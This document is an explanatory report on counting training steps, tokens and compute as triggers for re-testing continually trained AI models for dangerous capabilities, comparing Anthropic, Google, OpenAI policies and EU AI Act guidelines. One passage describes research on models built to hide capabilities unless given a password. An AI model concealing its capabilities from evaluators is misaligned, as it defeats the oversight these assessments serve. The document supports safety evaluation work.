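# Fine-tuning compute and update counts as triggers for reassessing AI models that keep training

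## What a training counter counts and what it would set off

Developers of large AI models usually test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Such a test covers one set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input text into output text. Developers often keep changing those weights afterwards as they correct faults, add skills, adapt the model to a customer's documents, or train it on data from its own use. With each change, the model people use differs a little more from the one evaluators tested, and at some point the old results may no longer apply to it.

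A serious assessment is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change, partly because evaluators often have to train the model themselves to find out what it can do. A *reassessment trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the developer must repeat the tests on a deployed model. Some triggers rest on judgement. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for a new risk assessment when "components are significantly modified" or operating conditions change, so somebody has to decide what counts as significant. A *training counter* would replace that judgement with a running total of the update steps, training tokens or computing operations used to train the model since its last full assessment. A developer can take these figures from its own training records. They measure the amount of training, so using them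 as a trigger requires an assumption about how much capability a given amount can add.

### The safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would make someone much better able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. A developer that waited for a test to show this level might act too late. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, argue that evaluators should treat measured capability as a lower bound, because later techniques may get more out of the same model. They suggest that developers leave a *safety buffer* by starting protective measures at a level below the one that worries them. A low pass mark can provide this buffer. In the 2023 procedure that Davidson and colleagues cite, Anthropic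 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and considered the warning level reached once the model passed half of the tasks.

Part of the buffer covers surprises that involve no change by the developer. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have repeatedly brought out hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. Only the rest of the buffer can cover further training.

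In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing a model in training at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that expresses capability as an amount of training compute. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, it may have grown fourfold and passed that level by the next, but it is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, so training can continue while the evaluators work. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but any such schedule needs an interval between tests that is smaller than the buffer.

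The interval and the buffer must be in the same unit to be compared. Effective compute works for both because it is already a measure of capability. With a plain count of steps or operations, the interval is an amount of training and the buffer is an amount of capability, so someone has to estimate how much capability a given amount of training adds.

### Steps, tokens and kinds of training

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training proceeds by *gradient steps*, also called updates. In one step, the training software runs a *batch* of examples through the model, works out which direction to change each trainable weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole data set, so the number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size.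 *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as a function that takes the old weights and a batch and returns new weights. The function includes every setting of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each move. A step counter records how many times the developer applied this function, but no details of the function, such as its learning rate.

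*Fine-tuning* is further training after pretraining, the long and expensive first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces attempts, a checking program or a second model scores them, and an update to the model makes the better ones more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Each update changes the model, so the next one generally needs new attempts.

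Developers can fine-tune a model without changing all its weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes the *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. Training changes only B and A.

*Continual training* applies any of these methods repeatedly to a model already in use. Such a model has no final version for evaluators to test, so a running total looks attractive.

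### From tokens to compute

Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes twice as many operations. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this from the matrix products involved. One product gives the gradient for a layer's weights, and another of the same size gives the gradient for the layer's input, which earlier layers need to compute their own gradients. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the run. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for these N should count only the weights in that part, according to *Estimation*, a guide to counting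 compute from the research group Epoch AI.

Training an adapter removes one of the three products, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. The error signal still has to pass through those weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The total compute is about 4ND plus a small term for the adapter itself. The 4ND figure also follows from the estimates in *DATE-LM* (2025). An adapter with a thousandth of the model's weights therefore saves only about a third of the compute.

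Generating text takes only forward passes, about 2ND. If an RL run generates each token once and trains on it once, the total is 8ND, the formula in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2ND for runs in which a frozen reference model also processes the text.

For a model with 70 billion weights pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That agrees with Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which puts Meta's Llama 3 70B at around twice the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek v3. If the developer then fine-tunes all the weights on 1,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each for five epochs, the run processes 10 million tokens and uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, two thirds of one millionth of the pretraining compute.

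| Work on the 70-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens | Formula | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 2ND | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training an adapter | 4ND | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Full fine-tuning | 6ND | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| RL, each token generated once and trained on once | 8ND | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A trigger set at one percent of pretraining compute would allow 15,000 of these full fine-tuning runs before it fired. One percent is already high by the standards of the field. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than one percent of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent.

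How to count compute for RL is more open to dispute. In the 8ND case, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute, but the share can be much higher. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an RL run on customer-service tasks in which an 8-billion-parameter model processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation, while only 108 million tokens entered training. One reason is that the model learns nothing under this algorithm from attempts at the same task that all receive the same score, so the software discards them. Generation made up 89 percent of the total of 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. (The run trained an adapter, so the 4ND formula would raise the share to about 92 percent.) A counter that covered only training operations would have registered about a ninth of this run's compute, while one that covered everything would have included the compute used on a great deal of text from which the model learned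 nothing.

### Where the counters disagree

The 1,000-example run takes 5,000 steps at a batch size of 1, 625 at 8, and 50 at 100, with the same tokens and compute each time. The RL run in *Divergent Paths* took about 100 steps (50 batches with two updates each) and used eleven times the compute of the 1,000-example run. A threshold of 500 steps would catch the small supervised run at a batch size of 8 and miss the large RL run.

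Adapters also change the compute and step totals by different amounts. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), two adapters of different sizes brought a small model to the same target as full fine-tuning with 0.95 and 0.85 times the compute, but 1.56 and 1.13 times the steps. Each condition had a single run, so the ratios are approximate. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5 to 20 percent in RL. On that assumption, a total in chip-hours would weigh RL more heavily than a total in FLOP.

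Tokens are not a uniform measure either. Thinking Machines estimate that a model absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token from RL than from supervised training when each attempt runs to thousands of tokens and gets one score at the end. By their figures, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. At one bit per attempt, those 5.3 million attempts supplied well under a megabyte of information. But a model can change considerably while absorbing little information. Gholipour and colleagues credit this type of training with producing self-reflection and shifts of strategy in the related model DeepSeek-R1.

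### Behaviour, elicitation and acquisition

A model's behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, and its capability is what it can do when someone seriously tries to get the best out of it. Hofstätter and colleagues built models that show certain capabilities only when given a password and otherwise behave as if they lacked them. Fine-tuning can also create this gap in less artificial ways, such as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests it could still fulfil. A training counter adds up training that changes either behaviour or capability, whereas an assessment for dangerous capabilities has to test for abilities that may not show in ordinary use.

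*Elicitation* brings out an ability that the model already has but does not reliably show. *Acquisition* gives it a new ability or body of knowledge. Donoway and colleagues, who call these eliciting and teaching, point out that test scores can be identical whether a capability is latent or absent, until someone trains the model. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than acquisition, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

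Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure the information directly. Their excess description length adds up the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = (sum of first-pass training losses) − n × (final test loss)

Loss here is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions, so the difference estimates how much predictive information the weights have gained from the data. A developer could compute it from training logs and a held-out test set. As a trigger, it could miss a dangerous skill, because the test set comes from the same source as the training data and may not test that skill.

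Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject equating supervised fine-tuning with elicitation and RL with acquisition, which would have allowed a separate threshold for each method. Their test is whether training extends the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling and search. Supervised fine-tuning can extend that set if the example answers come from a stronger system. RL often does not extend it, because developers commonly penalise departures from the original model. With such a penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer y a probability proportional to p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β), where p₀ is its original probability, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. An answer that was originally 1,000 times rarer than its rival overtakes it once its reward advantage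 exceeds about 6.9β. Near that point, a modest change in β can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one, and step, token and FLOP counts do not include β. Li and Liu concede that their notion has no unique estimator. The boundary between elicitation and acquisition moves with the sampling budget, so a developer cannot tell from the training method which of the two occurred in a run.

Side effects on other skills are just as hard to infer. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two adapters that both performed strongly on grade-school mathematics problems. On harder mathematics, one kept 44 percent of the original model's accuracy, while the other, a corrupted adapter that had recovered through compression, kept 97 percent. A control matched for the size of the weight change indicated that size alone did not explain the difference. The side effect in this case was a loss of ability,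 which is not dangerous in itself, but the result is evidence against using even the distance the weights have moved as a measure of capability change.

### The rate behind the threshold

If b is the buffer that remains after an assessment and r is the capability gained per unit on the counter, the threshold must be no higher than b/r. If r is roughly stable, a developer can measure it on a few runs and set the threshold from that. If r varies but has a known maximum, the developer can use that maximum, though this will cause some unnecessary tests. If a few runs have a very high r, a threshold low enough to account for them will set off a full assessment after almost every update. A threshold based on the average run will let those runs exceed the buffer before it sets off an assessment.

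Even well-behaved training does not have a constant r per step. In Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps produced the same improvement. The rate appears to vary much more across different kinds of fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues express gains as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match them. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, which used about 10 percent of pretraining compute, gave a factor of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. Fine-tuning on coding puzzles written by the model itself, which used about 0.04 percent, gave a factor of more than 22 on a coding benchmark. The compute shares differ 250-fold, but the gains overlap. These estimates come from other groups' results on different models, and Davidson and colleagues are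 not very confident in any single one. The rate may be far steadier within one recurring kind of training that keeps the same data source, algorithm and learning rate. If so, a developer could keep a separate counter and threshold for each kind.

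## What developers' safety policies say about compute and fine-tuning

The first safety policies from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published in 2023 or 2024, each set a multiple of effective compute that would trigger new tests for dangerous capabilities. The multiple was four for Anthropic, six for Google and two for OpenAI. Anthropic and Google measured their limits for fine-tuning in months. None of these first policies had a threshold in gradient steps, training tokens or fine-tuning FLOP. By mid-2026, Anthropic and Google had replaced their multiples with judgements about how much a model had changed.

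### How effective compute works

Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. A developer can't copy this figure from its training records, because the less efficient run never took place. Anthropic proposed estimating it from the model's capabilities, for example from cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

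Later definitions explicitly link effective compute to performance. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. In a similar footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, Google describes effective compute as a measure of performance that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute in one number. Google combines them using scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

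Neither footnote is a full recipe, but the definitions imply a procedure along these lines:

1. The developer trains several baseline models with the same methods and different amounts of compute C, and measures the loss L of each on a fixed set of relevant material.
2. It fits a curve to the results, typically L = E + A × C^(−α), where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove.
3. It measures the new model's loss on the same material and solves the curve for C, which gives an effective compute of (A / (L − E))^(1/α).
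4. It divides this by the effective compute of the last model it fully assessed. Under Anthropic's rule, a ratio of 4 or more sets off a new assessment.

If α is 0.05, for example, a fourfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a fall of about 7 percent in L − E, the part of the loss that compute can reduce. Solving the curve for C also magnifies errors. With the same α, a 1 percent error in the developer's estimate of L − E becomes an error of about 22 percent in its estimate of effective compute, and a 3 percent error becomes one of about 80 percent. So a developer needs good baselines to tell a threefold increase from a fourfold one.

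The increase in effective compute can differ widely from the increase in computing operations. Suppose a developer doubles the FLOP of its pretraining run and also finds better data and methods that halve the compute needed for any given loss. Effective compute rises fourfold, while recorded FLOP only doubles. The 1,000-example fine-tuning run described earlier would count as a fourfold increase if it improved performance as much as four times the pretraining would have, and as no increase if performance stayed the same. Because developers calculate effective compute from capability, it cannot be used to test whether training totals track capability.

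Google says a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, though it adds that no direct relationship exists. The upper figure follows from the 6ND formula if training data grows in proportion to model size, because compute then grows with the square of the size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45. The lower figure fits a model twice as large trained on three times the data.

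The result depends on the test material as well as the curve. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of data sets relevant to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science. Combining them can hide a large gain in one subject. For example, if a subject had a tenth of the weight in an average of logarithms, a tenfold increase in that subject alone would raise the combined figure by a factor of only about 1.26.

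Effective compute is also harder to measure during fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. RL rewards successful answers, so a model can become much better at a task without predicting ordinary text any better. Task scores could replace text-prediction loss, but small baseline models may fail every hard task, which would make their scores useless for fitting a curve. Anthropic called the metric an open research question and kept the option of replacing it.

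### Anthropic's changing schedule

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to new tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques. These were in addition to the tests required by the fourfold trigger, which applied even during a training run. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the three-month tests as, in practice, retests of its most capable model.

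Anthropic's 2023 policy, which sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, used a figure for fine-tuning effort to define which models were dangerous. A model belonged in level 3 if it could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Anthropic was thinking of someone who stole the weights, and noted that the thief could almost certainly remove the model's safety training within the same budget.

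This allowance suggests another way to set a training counter. If evaluators used 1 percent of the training compute trying to make a model dangerous and failed, the developer might reasonably fine-tune it up to a similar total before testing again. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 1 percent is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. The argument holds only if the evaluators used their compute at least as well as later trainers use theirs, with whatever data and methods have appeared by then, and this condition is hard to meet. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning) and best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts). It had also conceded in *Reflections* that there is "no clear distinction" between trying extremely hard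 to elicit a capability and training a model to have it. The result of an evaluator's fine-tuning also depends on the data the evaluator chose.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, dropped the 1 percent figure and the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval for fine-tuning from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic had also just missed the three-month deadline, finishing its most recent evaluations three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation.

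Three days matter little when a model is changing slowly. More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same review that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as one limitation of its misalignment assessment. If capabilities do not improve smoothly, testing at set intervals of compute or time does not guarantee a warning before a model becomes dangerous.

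Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy divided testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute on automated tests in risky domains had risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured this work "in calendar time, since we do not yet have a metric". A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordered an assessment.

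Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. For a fixed model, that delay is harmless as long as the buffer covers it. A model in continual training keeps changing during that month, so the decision applies to a version that people may no longer be using. A developer would have to freeze the deployed version during the tests or make the buffer large enough to cover another month of updates.

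If a model tested just below a danger threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. This follows the b/r rule. The policy did not provide a similar adjustment to the six-month trigger, but it did require informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of testing.

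When customers fine-tune a model through its products, Anthropic committed to filtering the training data and running automated checks that the model's harmlessness had not degraded. Those checks test behaviour, so to cover capability Anthropic included headroom in the main assessment for changes made through its fine-tuning products or by a thief in the months after testing. It acknowledged that estimating the effects of such changes was very difficult. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to run a full assessment of every customer's version, but the headroom has to be large enough to cover the most capable one.

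Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 in February, based on what it had learned from more than two years with the policy. It replaced the fourfold and six-month triggers with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskier internal ones. Version 3.4, effective July 2026, keeps this schedule and allows a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A change made just after the date a report describes could therefore wait about seven months before a regular report covered it. Each report must document evaluations of the models it covers, but Anthropic sets no maximum age for those evaluations.

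Larger changes can require an analysis between reports. Anthropic must publish one when it deploys a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses a significantly higher risk from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not quantify "significantly".

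Anthropic's rule suits continual training in one respect: it compares a new model with those the company has already analysed, so a long series of small updates would count together. If it compared each update only with the previous one, a model could change greatly without any single step looking significant. But the comparison covers all analysed models, including the strongest, so a small, cheap model could gain a great deal through fine-tuning and would not trigger a reassessment if it still fell short of the company's best. That is reasonable if the stronger model is available on the same terms and with the same safeguards, since the smaller one then gives a malicious user little that is new, but less reasonable if the smaller model has weaker safeguards.

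### Google's check at the end of a run

In 2024 Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called dangerous levels of capability Critical Capability Levels, and designed "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of such a level.

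The interval between tests was thus as large as the buffer. A model that narrowly failed the early warning evaluations at one test could grow sixfold and be almost at the dangerous level by the next, with hardly any room to continue training while evaluators worked. Anthropic's original numbers would have left such a model room to grow by a further factor of 1.5. Google's figures also did not cover a model that gains from both sources in one interval. If it grows nearly sixfold through pretraining and then benefits from three months of better fine-tuning, the combined gain can exceed a factor of 6.

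Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a full critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition takes account of how close the model already is to a dangerous level, since the same gain matters more when little buffer remains.

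To check the first condition, Google conducts "material capability change assessments" on various checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, after a post-training run. The assessments draw on the model's origin, size, input types, and scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the dangerous levels. These lighter tests are optional, but they are important because fine-tuning on a narrow subject could increase a dangerous skill without much effect on general benchmarks.

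Like Anthropic, Google compares the model with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment, so gradual changes add up. But the procedure depends on a training run ending. It fits a developer that trains a model for some weeks, stops, and releases the result as a new version. A model that learns from its users every night has no obvious last step. Its developer would have to check for material change every day if it treated each night as a run, and would never have to check if it treated the whole process as one run.

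Google's commitment to assess "various checkpoints" before and after deployment allows it to avoid the second outcome, but the framework does not specify how far apart those checkpoints should be. The developer could use a training counter to set the spacing, declaring a run complete after a certain number of updates, tokens or days and carrying out the lighter check at that point. A poorly chosen number would do less harm here than in a trigger for full assessments. A threshold that was too low would lead to some extra automated tests. If it were too high, the change would still appear at the next check, although a model that gained capabilities quickly could have been in use for the whole interval.

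Google also says it may test more often, or lower the alert thresholds that call for closer analysis, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer has become too small. The interval between tests can therefore depend on the rate of progress, but Google decides whether to adjust it.

### OpenAI's trigger

OpenAI began with the lowest multiple. In the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, it planned to evaluate models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Over the same growth in effective compute, testing at every doubling requires twice as many tests as testing at every fourfold increase.

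The second version, from April 2025, describes the kinds of change it covers: new frontier models, significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model (such as letting customers fine-tune it), and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The condition for incremental updates is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update's capability before it can know that the gain was unexpectedly large. It therefore needs frequent automated tests, much as Google does.

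OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. The company's September 2026 guidelines cover the safety documentation required before an RL run continues. Checks during a run suit continual training better than a check at the end, because they do not require training to stop for good. Their value depends on how far apart the developer spaces them and whether the documentation includes new capability tests.

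| Policy | Trigger based on capability | Provision for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | 4× effective compute | Retest every 3 months |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | 4× effective compute | 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | "Significantly more capable" | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| Google 1.0 (2024) | 6× effective compute | Every 3 months of progress |
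| Google 3.1 (2026) | Material change that could undermine the risk case | Check after each post-training run |
| OpenAI beta (2023) | More than 2× effective compute | No separate interval |
| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Unexpectedly large gain in an update | Covers newly enabled customer fine-tuning |

### How much change fits into six months

A time limit has practical advantages over a training counter. Developers cannot postpone it by using larger batches, and they don't have to agree on how to count RL compute. It also covers improvements that involve no training, such as better prompts or *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through tasks in several steps. But it doesn't track how much training has happened, since six months can include anything from one small correction to a model's tone to dozens of large RL runs.

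In defining a threshold for automated AI research, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gives a rough estimate that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic got this figure by multiplying growth factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements, and it called the last factor an informal estimate.

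At threefold a year, post-training alone would improve a model by a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six, and would take 15 months to reach a factor of 4. By that estimate, six months was a cautious limit for a model that changed only through post-training, and Anthropic gave up little safety when it doubled the interval. With all three sources of improvement combined, the leading models would improve by a factor of 2.4 in three months and 5.9 in six, and would pass the fourfold trigger in less than five months. A developer releasing a series of new models would therefore usually have reached the effective-compute trigger before the six-month limit.

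These annual averages are less reassuring for any particular run, because one run can produce a much larger gain. The coding-puzzle fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance on one benchmark as much as increasing pretraining compute more than 22-fold would, though this estimate is uncertain. A gain of that size in a dangerous skill a week after an assessment would immediately exceed a sixfold buffer, but the next scheduled test would be almost six months away.

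The average has probably also changed since 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)) and about 1.8 in three. If they doubled only every seven months, they would take six months to grow by a factor of about 1.8. So a fixed interval allows more change as progress speeds up.

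METR's figure measures progress across the best models available at each date. Much of that progress comes from new models with new pretraining, so a single model under continued fine-tuning might improve much more slowly. It might also improve faster for a while, if a new training method brings out a skill that its pretraining had left unused. The 3.2-fold increase is in time horizon, while Anthropic's old fourfold limit was in effective compute, so comparing them requires a conversion. METR's figure is better evidence about how often a developer should retest its whole range of models than about how long one model can go on training.

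A developer could shorten the interval between tests whenever measured progress accelerates, as Google's provision for more frequent tests would permit. It could also set limits on both elapsed time and the amount of training, and retest when either is reached. The training limit would trigger a retest after unusually heavy training, while the time limit would account for improvements in prompts and tools. Neither limit would detect a short training run with a very large effect.

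### Fixed numbers and discretion

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is much weaker against a promise to test than against a promise to pause, because a retest at every fourfold increase takes staff time and computing but does not by itself stop development.

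Anthropic found in 2024 that the science of evaluations was too immature to set a precise buffer. Without a reliable way to state the buffer in effective compute, developers cannot check whether a fourfold interval between assessments falls within it. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. Google likewise notes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

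The best argument for keeping a numerical trigger anyway comes from Anthropic's *Reflections*. Discussing which test results should count as a warning, the company argued that clear commitments made in advance help to resist production pressure to relax standards, though the thresholds may be crude or arbitrary. The same reasoning applies to the timing of tests. A developer in a hurry to release an update has an incentive to decide that the update is not significantly more capable, and a fixed trigger requires testing regardless of that decision.

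In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy weakens that disincentive, and so might make Anthropic's judgements more candid. Williams and Freund say they were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer study. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, and they value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed.

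Williams and Freund remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Version 3.4 requires an external review only if a report contains significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one. Anthropic says that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, and that it is treating them as an experiment. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create those organisations by committing to work with them.

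The main advantage of a training counter over the newer rules is that outsiders can check it more easily. An auditor with access to the training records could tell whether a developer had exceeded a limit on steps or FLOP since its last assessment. To tell whether a model had become "significantly more capable", the auditor would need test results on the current version, which the developer may not have produced if it had already decided that the change was too small to matter.

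## How laws count compute spent on changing a model

Several laws already count the compute spent on a model, including compute spent after its first training run. They mostly use the total to decide which companies have duties, which requires sorting models only roughly by capability, usually once. A compute total is harder to use for deciding when a regulated company must retest a model, because the threshold has to catch changes within one model, and these can matter even when they take very few FLOP.

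### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

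The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed FLOP threshold sooner than people who make the same change to small ones. With a ratio, model size cancels out, so for full fine-tuning, a third of the original training compute means a third as many tokens.

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier would become its provider after using 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for full fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. The 1,000-example run used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a company would have to repeat it 500,000 times to reach the threshold. If the company trained an adapter instead, it would reach the threshold after 7.5 trillion tokens.

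If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Unless the Commission has designated the example model as having systemic risk, its fallback would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 79 billion tokens. This is 63 times stricter than the ordinary rule, so modifiers have a good reason to find out how much compute the original developer used.

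The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This figure is only an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and the Commission does not claim that smaller modifications leave capabilities unchanged. It acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A high threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies the paperwork of a model developer, but it would be a poor trigger for retesting because fine-tuning typically uses less than one percent of the original training compute.

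A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own change, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

The guidelines leave unclear whether compute from successive changes should be added together. The criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", so a company that updates a model every night could argue that each night's training is a separate modification. Google's check at the end of a training run has the same weakness.

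### A provider's own later training

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. When a provider keeps training its own model, before or after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model, no matter how much training the provider adds. The model's *lifecycle* starts with the large pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to it.

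This avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a different one. Instead, the provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

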